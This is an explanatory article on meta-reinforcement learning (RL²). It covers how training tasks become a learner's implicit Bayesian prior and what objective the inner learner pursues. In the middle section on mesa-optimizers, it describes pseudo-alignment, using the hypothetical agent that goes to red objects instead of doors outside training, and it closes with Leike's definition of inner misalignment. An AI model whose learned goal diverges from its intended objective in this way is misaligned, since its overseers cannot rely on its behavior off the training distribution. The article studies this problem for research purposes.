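# The Implicit Prior and Objective of a Meta-Learned Agent

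## Two levels of learning and the question of the inner learner's objective

Meta-reinforcement learning trains artificial agents to pick up new tasks on their own. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into actions, until the network earns a high reward on some task. Meta-reinforcement learning does the same over a family of tasks, usually with a network that has a memory. If training succeeds, the network can face an unfamiliar task from the family, try a few things, keep the results in memory and improve, without any change to its weights. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Kitchens differ in their layout and in where the pots are kept, so the makers train the robot in many kitchens before selling it, and it can then quickly find its way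 around a new one.

Meta-learning involves two learning processes, one inside the other. The slow outer loop changes the network's weights across many tasks. The fast inner loop, or inner learner, is whatever adaptive procedure the trained network carries out in its memory while it works on a single task. Engineers specify the outer loop's objective in code, but they do not specify one for the inner learner. It is not obvious that the inner learner has an objective, or that it would be the same as the engineers' if it did.

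### How RL² works

The simplest version of the method dates from 2016, when two groups published nearly the same design: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. The name RL², for reinforcement learning that produces reinforcement learning, now covers both. Both groups tested it on bandits, a standard toy problem named after slot machines. A two-armed bandit has two levers ("arms"). Each arm pays 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the player wants to collect as much as possible in a limited number of pulls without knowing the probabilities. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, meta-training goes like this:

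1. A program draws a task from the task distribution. Here that means drawing two payout probabilities, each uniformly between 0 and 1, which then stay fixed for 100 pulls.
2. The program resets the network's memory to its starting state.
3. The network chooses an arm, and the bandit pays 1 or 0.
4. The network receives three inputs (the arm it just pulled, the payment and the number of the current step), updates its memory and chooses again. This repeats until the 100 pulls are over.
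5. The outer algorithm, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, adjusts the weights so that choices followed by higher totals become more likely. Then the program draws a new bandit.

Wang and colleagues ran this for 20,000 bandits, then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new ones.

The network's only input is its own history of pulls and payments. It never receives the bandit's two payout probabilities or a label identifying the bandit. The payout probabilities are the latent task, the hidden parameters that determine which task the learner faces. The network also never receives its average score over all bandits, which the outer algorithm is increasing.

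Duan and colleagues describe a more general arrangement, in which a task can last for several episodes. In their maze experiment, for instance, the agent searches for a target, goes back to a starting position and searches again, while the maze and the target stay where they were. The network's memory carries over from one episode to the next, and the program wipes it only when a new task begins. Duan and colleagues call the whole stretch of time on one task a trial. (Wang and colleagues use the words the other way round: their "episode" is the whole stretch, and their "trial" is a single pull.)

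This training produces a learner because the bandit changes from trial to trial and its identity stays hidden, so no fixed sequence of pulls does well on average. A network can score above chance only if its later pulls depend on earlier rewards. It also doesn't have to be programmed to explore. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial on the field, explains that the objective itself encourages exploration, since what the network finds out early raises its reward for the rest of the trial.

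On two-armed bandits, the network of Wang and colleagues lost less reward than the widely used algorithms Thompson sampling and UCB, and somewhat more than the Gittins index, a calculation that gives the best possible play for certain bandits. (Their curve averages the best five of 100 training configurations, so it shows what the method can achieve, not its typical performance.) With ten arms and 100 pulls, the network of Duan and colleagues collected an average reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random play. A network can beat the index here because the index is optimal for an endless game with discounting, and this game stops after 100 pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, against 463.7 for the index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to copy the index's play, and the copy performed as well as the index. The architecture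 could therefore represent the better strategy, but the outer algorithm had failed to find it.

Researchers still use this design. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model over sequences of up to three attempts at the same task. The model's memory consisted of its earlier attempts and its written reflections on them.

### Three quantities called reward

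Much of the confusion about what an inner learner wants comes from the word "reward", which covers three different things in this set-up.

The current task has a reward rule. In the bandit, the rule is the two reward probabilities, and in the maze, it is that reaching a particular spot gives a reward. The rule is part of the latent task and holds whether or not the network has learned anything about it.

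After each pull, the network also receives the reward, a 1 or 0, as an input. This number is an observation like any other, and it serves as evidence about the rule. Most reinforcement learning agents do not need the reward as an input, because the rule never changes and training can build it into the weights. Beck and colleagues explain that a meta-trained agent does need it, because the rule is among the things the agent has to discover. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, performance on the bandits fell to chance.

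Finally, the outer return is the total reward over a trial, averaged over the task distribution. The outer algorithm estimates this return from sampled trials and uses the estimate to change the network's weights. The return affects the network from outside and only during training.

In the bandit experiment one payment plays two of these parts. Wang and colleagues feed the same number to the network as an input and to the outer algorithm as a score, which makes it easy to think of them as one thing. Other designs pull them apart:

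- Beck and colleagues describe a setting in which the first few episodes of a trial are free. The network still receives the rewards from those episodes, but they do not count towards the outer return. A network with free episodes can afford risks that one without them cannot, on exactly the same tasks.
- Jiang and colleagues weight later attempts less than earlier ones. By default each attempt counts for 0.6 of the one before, and changing that factor alters how much exploration the training encourages without touching the rule of any task.
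- Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, train language models on games such as Wordle and Blackjack, with three attempts at each. In their formal description the model's history includes a reward for every step. The outer algorithm ignores the games' own step-by-step rewards and counts only how many times the model completes the task.

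The reward input can also be dropped if other inputs carry the same information. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that a designer has to pass in the reward separately only if the network could not work it out from its actions and other observations. For example, an agent that can see it has reached the target has little need for a separate reward signal. This is one reason why *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, treats RL² as the normal case. The essay lists four ingredients for RL²: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with the agent's past actions, a memory, and a distribution of tasks. Many ordinary training runs have all four, at least if a maze with a random starting position counts as a distribution of tasks, as it does in the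 essay.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes-optimal play

Discussions of what these networks learn use terms from Bayesian statistics. Here, θ is the latent task and h is the history of pulls and rewards so far in the current trial.

The prior gives the probability of each possible task before any evidence comes in:

P(θ)

The posterior gives the probabilities after the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each task by the probability that this task would have produced the observed payments, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

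P(θ | h) = P(θ) · P(h | θ) / Σ P(θ′) · P(h | θ′), with the sum running over all tasks θ′

A policy, a rule for choosing actions from histories, is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward when one averages over tasks according to the prior:

π* = the policy π that maximizes Σ P(θ) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | θ, π], with the sum running over all tasks θ

Here r₁ to r_T are the rewards at the steps of the trial, and E stands for the average over chance events.

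Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, use a bandit simple enough to check all this by hand. One arm always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and a trial lasts ten pulls. The prior assigns probability one half to each of the two tasks, left arm good or right arm good. A single pull reveals which arm is good. For example, after a reward of 1 from the left arm, the posterior probability that left is the good arm is 1. The Bayes-optimal policy is to pull either arm first and the good arm from then on. Its total reward is 10 half the time and 9 the other half, for an average of 9.5. Their trained network achieved the same average.

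Alver and Precup also asked what the network keeps in its memory. They trained a second network, wiped its memory between pulls and, after the first pull, told it which of the two tasks it faced. It learned at a similar rate and ended up playing the same way. They conclude that the ordinary network's memory holds a belief about which task it is in. The comparison fits that conclusion well, although a problem this small gives the network little else that would be useful to remember.

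Evidence builds up more slowly in the uniform bandits of Wang and colleagues. If an arm has given w rewards in n pulls, a Bayesian with the uniform prior expects the next pull to give a reward with probability (w + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the left arm has given two rewards in three pulls and the right arm is untried, so the estimates are 3/5 and 1/2. The left arm is the better choice if one pull remains, but the right arm is better if 97 remain, because its reward probability may turn out to be much higher than 3/5 and there is plenty of time to switch back if it is not. Bayes-optimal play therefore explores the right amount for the prior and the time available, without a separate exploration bonus.

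Building a Bayesian model by hand requires writing down the prior. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) presents meta-learning as a way around this, since the designer only has to supply examples of tasks. Duan and colleagues likewise remark that their task distribution "reflects the prior that we would like to distill into the agent". The resulting prior is implicit, in that no one wrote it down but one can infer it from the learner's behavior. Ortega and colleagues derive why training has this effect. But a prior alone does not determine what a Bayes-optimal agent does. The formula for π* also contains the rewards r₁ to r_T, so anyone who describes a trained network as Bayes-optimal has to say which rewards those are and whether the network itself in any sense pursues them.

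### Mesa-optimizers and their objectives

The standard terms for that last question come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its human designer did the searching. A training algorithm such as gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word that they use as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses in its own search is its mesa-objective.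 The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

Programmers set the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective the base optimizer found that scored well in training. A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective both on the training distribution and outside it. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded in training for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, a robustly aligned agent will go to a door, while a pseudo-aligned one may go to a red object. The agent may also fail to do either.

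In RL² the base objective is the outer return, but it is less clear whether there is a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues cite Duan and colleagues in a footnote as part of the evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. Later they describe both 2016 papers as claiming to have produced networks with a learning procedure of their own. They judge that this line of work "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers" of any machine learning research at the time, but they do not call an RL² network a mesa-optimizer. They also describe a network that stores state across episodes as "completely hypothetical". RL² does keep memory across episodes within a trial, so they presumably meant memory that outlasts a trial. Conjecture's essay does call RL² an instance of learned optimization, but it is disputed whether adapting to a bandit involves the internal search that the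 definition requires.

When a network settles on the better arm of the bandit, its goal could be explained in three ways. In the first, the network pursues the current task's reward, which it infers from its history. In the second, its only goal is the outer return, which meta-training scored, and it infers the current task as a means to that goal. In the third, it has no goal that is fixed outside training. Its weights produce choices that earn high reward on the kinds of history that training supplied, but this doesn't determine what, if anything, it would pursue in other circumstances. Under all three explanations, a fully trained network would pull the same arms on a bandit from the training distribution.

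## How the training tasks become the learner's prior

Ortega and colleagues showed mathematically that a fully trained network will act as if it had a prior and updated it correctly, even though no line of an RL² training program applies Bayes' rule. The derivation is simplest for a network that only predicts and earns no reward.

### Averaging over hidden tasks

Suppose a program picks a coin θ with probability P(θ) and flips it several times. Before each flip, the network gives a probability for heads. Let x stand for the whole sequence of flips, and π(x) for the probability that the network gives to that sequence, which is the product of its probabilities for the individual flips. Training penalizes the network by the log-loss, −log π(x), which is large if the network gave a low probability to what then happened. The average penalty is

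L(π) = Σ P(θ) · P(x | θ) · (−log π(x)), with the sum running over all coins θ and all sequences x

The penalty depends on x but not on θ, because the network never receives the coin's identity. The sum over coins can therefore come first:

P(x) = Σ P(θ) · P(x | θ), with the sum running over all coins θ

L(π) = Σ P(x) · (−log π(x)), with the sum running over all sequences x

P(x) is the mixture of the coins, or how often the sequence x turns up in training, whichever coin produced it. A standard result in information theory is that L(π) equals the entropy of P(x), which does not depend on π, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P(x) and π(x), a measure of mismatch that is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives every sequence its mixture probability.

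A mixture may sound like a fixed average that ignores the evidence. It adapts, though, as soon as one asks it for the next flip. If h is the history so far, the probability of the next flip is the probability of h and that flip together, divided by the probability of h:

π*(next | h) = Σ P(θ) · P(h | θ) · P(next | θ, h) / P(h) = Σ P(θ | h) · P(next | θ, h)

The second step uses Bayes' rule, since P(θ) · P(h | θ) / P(h) is the posterior probability of θ. The best possible network therefore predicts by averaging over all the coins, weighting each by its posterior probability. The prior is P(θ), the probability with which the program drew each coin during training.

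The result depends on three conditions. First, the network must be able to represent the optimal predictor, which includes having enough memory to do so (realizability). Second, training must reach or come close to the minimum of the loss. Third, the network's memory must start every trial in the same state. If the starting state varied with the task, it could reveal which task was coming, and the network would no longer have to average over all the tasks.

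The derivation does not cover combinations of input and memory state that never occurred in training, or sequences longer than the training sequences. Ortega and colleagues caution that the network's behavior in these cases depends on how it happens to generalize.

### Two learners and the same coin

The program trains two networks that meet all three conditions. It trains the "uniform learner" on coins whose bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It trains the "trick-coin learner" on coins, 90% of which are fair and 10% of which have two heads. Both networks then receive two heads in a row as input.

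The uniform learner predicts heads with probability (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4, by the formula given earlier for bandit arms. We can find the trick-coin learner's prediction by counting training trials. Out of 2,000 coins, 1,800 are fair and 200 have two heads. The first two flips are both heads on about 450 of the fair coins and on all 200 trick coins. The third flip is also heads on about 225 of those 450 fair coins and on all 200 trick coins. So of the 650 training trials that began with two heads, about 425 continued with a third, a proportion of 0.65. A network that learns to match this proportion makes the prediction Bayes' rule requires without computing a posterior. This is what Ortega and colleagues mean when they call the training data Bayes-filtered.

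Other histories separate the two learners further:

| Flips so far | Uniform learner's probability of heads | Trick-coin learner's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 heads | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 4 heads | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 10 heads | 0.92 | above 0.99 |
| 10 heads, then 1 tail | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 80 heads and 20 tails | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The last two rows are typical of a coin with bias 0.8. The uniform learner's prediction gradually approaches 0.8. The trick-coin learner may become confident for a while that the coin has two heads, but the first tail rules that out, leaving only the fair coin. It then predicts 0.5 regardless of further evidence, because a bias of 0.8 had zero prior probability and multiplying zero by a likelihood gives zero.

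The extra log-loss from this error has no upper limit. For any task with positive prior probability, Ortega and colleagues give an upper bound of log(1/P(θ)) on the log-loss the ideal learner can accumulate beyond that of a predictor that knew the task from the start. For the two-headed coin, this bound is 3.3 bits, however long the trial. But on the coin of bias 0.8, the trick-coin learner loses about 0.28 bits more per flip than a predictor that knows the bias, for as long as the flipping continues.

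A real network trained on the trick coins might do better or worse than this. A fair coin gives 80 or more heads in 100 flips only about once in two billion attempts, so training would almost never have included such a history.

### The version for return

Reward brings in the network's own choices. The history h now contains actions as well as observations, and training maximizes the outer return. To find the best action after h, one needs the value of each action a:

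Q(a | h) = Σ P(θ | h) · E[reward from now until the end of the trial | θ, h, a], with the sum running over all tasks θ

The expectation assumes that the learner then makes the best choices it can without being told θ. The Bayes-optimal policy picks the action with the highest value. The expectation weights each task by its posterior probability because that is the task's share of the training trials that reach history h and continue with action a. The average reward over those trials therefore equals Q(a | h).

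The learner's actions are not evidence about the task. The probability of a history is the product of the learner's probabilities for its actions and the task's probabilities for its observations. The learner chose its actions without knowing θ, so their factors are the same for every task and cancel out of Bayes' rule. If the learner pulls the left arm nine times, the evidence about whether that arm is good comes from the rewards, not from the learner's choice to pull it.

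Training is difficult in practice because the data now depend on the policy, and the optimal policy isn't known in advance. In the procedure of Ortega and colleagues, the network first estimates action values while choosing almost at random, and the program then slowly increases how strongly the choices favor the action with the highest estimate. Convergence is harder to achieve than in prediction. Unlike in prediction, training also doesn't determine what the network would do after a history that the final policy never reaches, because such a history contributes nothing to the outer return.

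A learner's prior affects which bets it should take. Suppose each learner can pay 0.70 before a flip for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. After two heads, a learner with the uniform prior should buy the ticket, since it is worth 0.75 on average, and a learner with the trick-coin prior should decline, since it is worth 0.65. An observer who saw only the refusal could also explain it by a different payoff, so inferring the prior from an action requires knowing the rewards.

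### Trained networks compared with exact solutions

Actual networks have limited memory and finite training. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how close such networks come to the Bayesian solution on 14 families of tasks simple enough for that solution to be known. Ten were prediction tasks involving coins, three-sided dice, and numbers drawn from bell curves or exponential distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every trial lasted 20 steps. For each family, the researchers trained ten LSTMs from different random starting weights. An LSTM is a recurrent network that passes a memory state from each step to the next.

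For prediction, they measured behavioral distance as the KL divergence between the Bayesian forecast and the network's forecast, summed over the 20 steps and averaged over 500 trials. In every family, the median distance was above 3 before training and below 0.07 afterwards. For bandits they compared rewards instead, because several policies can be equally good. The gap between the network's reward and the benchmark's was between 0.08 and 0.42 before training and 0.01 or less afterwards. The benchmark was the Gittins index, which is only approximately optimal over 20 steps, so this comparison is slightly less strict.

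The ten networks in each family behaved differently early in training but later converged on the same behavior. The researchers describe the Bayes-optimal policy as a fixed point of training, meaning that training stops changing a network once it reaches that policy. Networks trained on 20 steps still did well when tested on 30.

Two machines can behave alike but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also used a test from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if every memory state of the second can be translated into a state of the first that gives the same outputs from then on. If each simulates the other, the machines are computationally equivalent. The researchers fed the same inputs to a trained network and the Bayesian solution, and trained a small additional network to translate between their memory states. Then they placed the translated states in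 the receiving machine and compared its outputs with those of the original machine.

When the network's states were translated into states of the Bayesian solution, the Bayesian solution gave nearly the same outputs as the network. The opposite translation was less reliable. The outputs differed noticeably on several prediction tasks, and on the bandits the mismatch was about as large after training as before.

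Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. A Bayesian predicting coin flips reaches the same memory state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because both contain two heads and one tail. A network may end up in two different states that produce the same forecast. The single Bayesian state then can't be translated back into both, even though both can be translated into it. This explanation for the mismatch is plausible because nothing in the training objective rewards a network for discarding useless detail. Their method may also contribute. It translated only the few main dimensions of the network's memory and set the rest to their average values, which could disturb the outputs by itself.

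The agreement between memory states is weaker evidence than the agreement between outputs, because on the bandit tasks even untrained networks' states translated fairly well. A large random network tends to produce a different memory state for each history, and a flexible translator can use those differences.

The researchers also tried networks that broke the realizability condition. These had no lasting memory and saw only a fixed number of recent steps. With a short window, they performed much worse. Extending the window to the whole trial almost closed the gap on some tasks, but on others their performance leveled off below the LSTM's.

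The comparison supports the theorem well for small tasks drawn from the training distribution. The test trials came from the same distributions as the training trials, so the comparison doesn't show how the networks behave on tasks from other distributions.

### The nominal distribution or the tasks actually seen

A training run can have two candidates for P(θ). Suppose an engineer designs a random maze generator, uses it to make 1,000 mazes, and trains an agent on those mazes repeatedly. The nominal distribution is the generator's, which covers endlessly many mazes, but the training loss uses only the 1,000. By the derivation above, the optimal learner should have the distribution over those 1,000 mazes as its prior, and should treat any new maze as one of them. The difference matters a lot when tasks repeat, but hardly matters if the program draws a new task for every trial, as in the bandit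 experiments of Wang and colleagues.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested this on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes the whole sequence so far as input, which serves as its memory. Each task was a hidden list w of eight numbers. Each example consisted of eight inputs and a target, which was the sum of the inputs weighted by w, plus random noise. The transformer saw up to 16 examples from one task and had to predict each target before seeing it. Training used M tasks, drawn once from a bell-curve distribution and then reused with fresh examples.

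Both candidate priors lead to a known formula. With the list as the prior, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of the M training tasks, where

weight of task i ∝ exp(−S_i / 2σ²)

S_i is task i's total squared error on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. When the prior is the bell curve, the best estimate comes from ridge regression, an ordinary line fit that also pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero. Other researchers call the first formula the memorizing predictor and ridge regression the generalizing predictor.

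With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression. Up to about 16,000 tasks, training longer on the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorizing predictor, as the theory would suggest. Surprisingly, from about 33,000 tasks on, longer training made it more like ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor still had the lower training loss. The transformer then solved new tasks almost optimally because training had not minimized its loss.

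Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer had memorized the tasks in a blurred form. They replaced each point in the memorizing prior with a small bell curve and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor. They also found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, and that a smaller transformer had a threshold of only 2,000 to 4,000 tasks.

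They called the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian, because it is not optimal for the training distribution. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, prefer to say that it is Bayesian with a different prior, and they offer an account of which prior wins. They treat training itself as a choice between the two predictors, with these log-odds in favor of memorizing:

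η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is than the generalizing predictor's on the training tasks. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. They chose the constants α, β and γ by fitting the formula to trained networks. The first term is the memorizing predictor's advantage in fit, which grows with training. The second is a penalty on the memorizing predictor, which becomes more complex as tasks are added because it has to store every task.

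The formula explains transient generalization, in which a network trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behaves like the simple, generalizing predictor and later switches to memorizing. The switch happens once the memorizing predictor's advantage in fit exceeds the penalty for its complexity. Adding tasks delays the switch because it makes the memorizing predictor more complex and reduces its advantage in fit. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on a classification task and on drawing balls from urns. With just three fitted constants, it predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 on regression, though they tested these predictions only on sequences from the training tasks.

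Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about the effect of longer training. In their urn experiments, even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorizing them. If that holds generally, the threshold Raventós and colleagues found may only be the number of tasks above which the drift is too slow to notice. Raventós and colleagues had tried to rule out undertraining by training their small transformers four times as long, and the threshold did not move.

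Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, suggest that both could be right, for different numbers of tasks. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences where each symbol depends only on the one before, and found evidence of two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower threshold, the network memorizes the chains without first learning to generalize well. Between the two, it generalizes and later switches to memorizing. Above the upper one, it appears to generalize permanently, because it can't reliably store and retrieve the individual chains. The upper threshold is partly extrapolated from the time before the switch, which grew so steeply with the number of chains that it seemed to become infinite at a finite number.

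Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuits responsible. The memorizing network condenses the sequence into a summary that identifies the chain, then retrieves that chain's stored probabilities. The generalizing network looks up earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counts what followed them. It stores no description of the bell curve or any other distribution over tasks. Its prior is implicit in how its counting procedure behaves, so a search for a list of beliefs inside such a network could easily fail even when the Bayesian description fits perfectly.

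Theoretical work finds similar results in models simple enough to solve. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies documents generated from a fixed set of topics. Above a threshold of diversity, the general solution appears first and is later replaced by the specialized one. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds separate phases of memorization and generalization. The loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that diverse training can let a model generalize to regions where the training distribution has zero density.

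Only an ideal learner's prior therefore matches the distribution of training tasks exactly. A real network's prior also depends on the number of tasks, the length of training and the size of the network. Extra capacity moves the prior toward the specific tasks used in training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more, and among the smaller transformers that Raventós and colleagues tested, extra capacity raised the number of training tasks needed before a network generalized beyond them. None of these experiments rewarded a network for its actions, so RL² agents may not have the same thresholds.

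### What a prompt can draw out of the prior

After training, the only way to influence the learner without changing its weights is through its input. A prompt, in this setting, is an invented history placed before the real one. An ideal Bayesian learner treats it as evidence, so a prompt can move probability between tasks but cannot give any to a task that had none. For example, no prompt can make the trick-coin learner treat a coin as having a bias of 0.8. A prompt of four heads brings its forecast of heads close to that, at 0.82, but a fifth head raises the forecast to 0.89, and a tail lowers it to 0.50 permanently.

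Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, worked out which targets a prompt can reach. A long enough prompt can reach any single task with positive prior probability, because it concentrates the posterior on that task. But a prompt may be unable to reach a task that requires behavior unlike anything in training. Less obviously, it may also be unable to reach a mixture of tasks, even if every task in the mixture was common in training.

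They demonstrated this with an LSTM and a transformer trained on coins of uniformly distributed bias. The two targets were a single coin of bias 0.2 and a mixture in which the coin has bias 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. A learner suited to the mixture would need only a few flips to decide between the two biases. But from a uniform prior, every history of flips produces a posterior with a single peak, whose variance after n flips is at most 1/(4n). A prompt with many heads puts the peak near 0.8, one with many tails puts it near 0.2, and a balanced prompt puts it at 0.5, which is not the bias of either coin in the mixture.

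The experiments also tested soft prompts, which are vectors that a training algorithm tunes and feeds directly into the network. These vectors need not correspond to any real sequence of flips. A soft prompt of six vectors made both networks optimal on the single coin, while even the best sequence of six actual flips did not. On the mixture, soft prompts helped but fell short of the optimum even with 25 vectors, whereas retraining all the weights reached it.

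So the Bayesian limit held even for inputs the theory does not strictly cover. But a network's performance with a soft prompt is poor evidence of what the network has learned. Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt could bring an untrained transformer close to optimal prediction on both the mixture and the uniform coins, at least for sequences up to the length used in tuning. That network had learned no prior from any tasks, so its predictions came from tuning the prompt to work with its random weights.

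### Reading the prior off behavior

A single forecast is not enough to recover a learner's prior. The trick-coin learner forecasts 0.55 for the first flip, and so does a learner certain that the coin's bias is 0.55. The two differ only in how their forecasts change as they see flips.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use this fact to recover the whole prior. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, lets the network generate its own data:

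1. Start with an empty history and read off the network's probability for the first flip.
2. Draw a flip at random with that probability and add it to the history.
3. Repeat until the sequence is long, and record the proportion of heads. This number is one sample from the implicit prior.
4. Start again from an empty history, many times over, and plot the results.

For the trick-coin learner, about 10% of the sequences would be all heads, and the fraction of heads in the rest would settle near one half, so the plot would show the composition of the training collection. For a learner certain that the probability of heads is 0.55, the fraction would settle near 0.55 in every sequence. Starting from a real history instead of an empty one gives samples from the posterior.

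Aswadi and colleagues tried the method on a transformer trained on coins of uniformly distributed bias. The recovered prior was close to uniform, and after a history of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the recovered posterior closely followed the exact posterior. They then repeated the regression experiment with only eight training tasks, and the samples clustered around those eight tasks instead of following the bell curve. With more tasks, the recovered posteriors moved from the memorizing predictor towards the generalizing one, and with 32 tasks they showed transient generalization. The shift between priors therefore appears in the network's implied beliefs about tasks as well as in its forecasts.

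The method assumes that the sequences the network generates follow certain symmetries, but a trained network may satisfy these only roughly. For coin flips, the order of past results should not affect their probability. Mikulik and colleagues suspected that this assumption had failed when their networks seemed to distinguish heads-tails-heads from tails-heads-heads. In the regression experiment with eight tasks, a history from outside the training set gave a posterior that matched neither predictor. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the transformer's posterior really was unusual there or the method had failed.

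Predictive Monte Carlo also needs a network that forecasts the observations it will receive. An RL² bandit player outputs only a choice of arm, so it cannot generate the rewards needed to continue the history. Its implicit prior has to be inferred from its choices, which depend on the rewards as well as on the prior.

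## The view that the learner pursues the reward it infers for the current task

The simplest account of a meta-trained learner's goal is that it pursues whatever the current task rewards, as far as it can tell from its history. This fits how trained networks behave. In Alver and Precup's ten-pull bandit, for example, after the first pull the network always goes for the arm that gives reward in that trial, which is the left arm in only half the trials. The weights are the same in every trial, so the difference in its choices must come from the history.

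### An average over the possible reward rules

The learner is often unsure which reward rule applies. Let R(a, θ) be the average reward for action a in task θ. After history h, a Bayes-optimal learner expects action a to bring an immediate reward of

R̄(a | h) = Σ P(θ | h) · R(a, θ), with the sum running over all tasks θ

Suppose there are two possible rules. Under rule A, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. Under rule B, these rewards are swapped. Action C gives 0.7 under both rules, and the learner has one action left. If it gives rule A a probability of 60%, the expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 for action A, 0.4 for action B and 0.7 for action C, so it picks C. It switches to action A when the probability of rule A rises above 70%. At 80%, for example, the expected reward for action A is 0.8.

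Rule A is more likely, at 60%, and action A is the best action under it. The learner still picks action C, which is not the best under either rule. Its objective is therefore the average of the rules, weighted by their posterior probabilities, rather than the single rule it thinks most likely. This average (0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 for the three actions) matches neither rule, but it approaches the actual rule as evidence accumulates.

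The same holds for longer plans. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved that an agent that is uncertain about the reward function does best, on average, by following the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function. Their proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy π is a weighted sum of the rewards R(s) in the different states s:

V(π, R) = Σ w(s, π) · R(s), with the sum running over all states s

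The weight w(s, π) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less. It does not depend on the rewards, so averaging over reward functions replaces each R(s) with its mean. The policy that does best on average across the reward functions is therefore the best policy for the mean rewards. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state and that its beliefs about the rewards stay the same while it acts.

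A meta-trained learner's beliefs change while it acts. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) handles this in a standard way, by treating the learner's current belief as part of its state, like its position in a maze. The reward in each state is the average under the belief, and an action can be valuable because it improves the belief. With two actions left and visible payments, the learner in the example never starts with C, because trying A reveals the rule and the last action is then certain to pay 1. When its belief is at 60%, starting with A is worth 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, while choosing C twice is worth 1.4.

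Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate the difference between averaging and guessing with a grid in which a goal is hidden in one of several cells. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells in an efficient order. Posterior sampling, another common method, picks one possible cell at random, takes the shortest route there and guesses again if the goal is elsewhere, so it often crosses cells it has already searched. From the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent performed as well as an agent that already knew where the goal was. Their own network reached that level in the third episode, while posterior sampling took six.

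This network learns an explicit summary of its belief. According to *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an RL² network instead keeps its belief implicitly in its recurrent memory. The formula for R̄ therefore describes the choices of a well-trained network, which need not calculate the average this way.

### Leike's definition of inner misalignment

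The alignment researcher Jan Leike defines misalignment in terms of the reward that a learner represents. His essay *What is inner alignment?* starts from RL² and removes the rewards at test time, so the network must also train without seeing them. During each trial it receives only observations. After the trial, the outer algorithm adds up the discounted rewards, using a reward function available only in training, and adjusts the weights.

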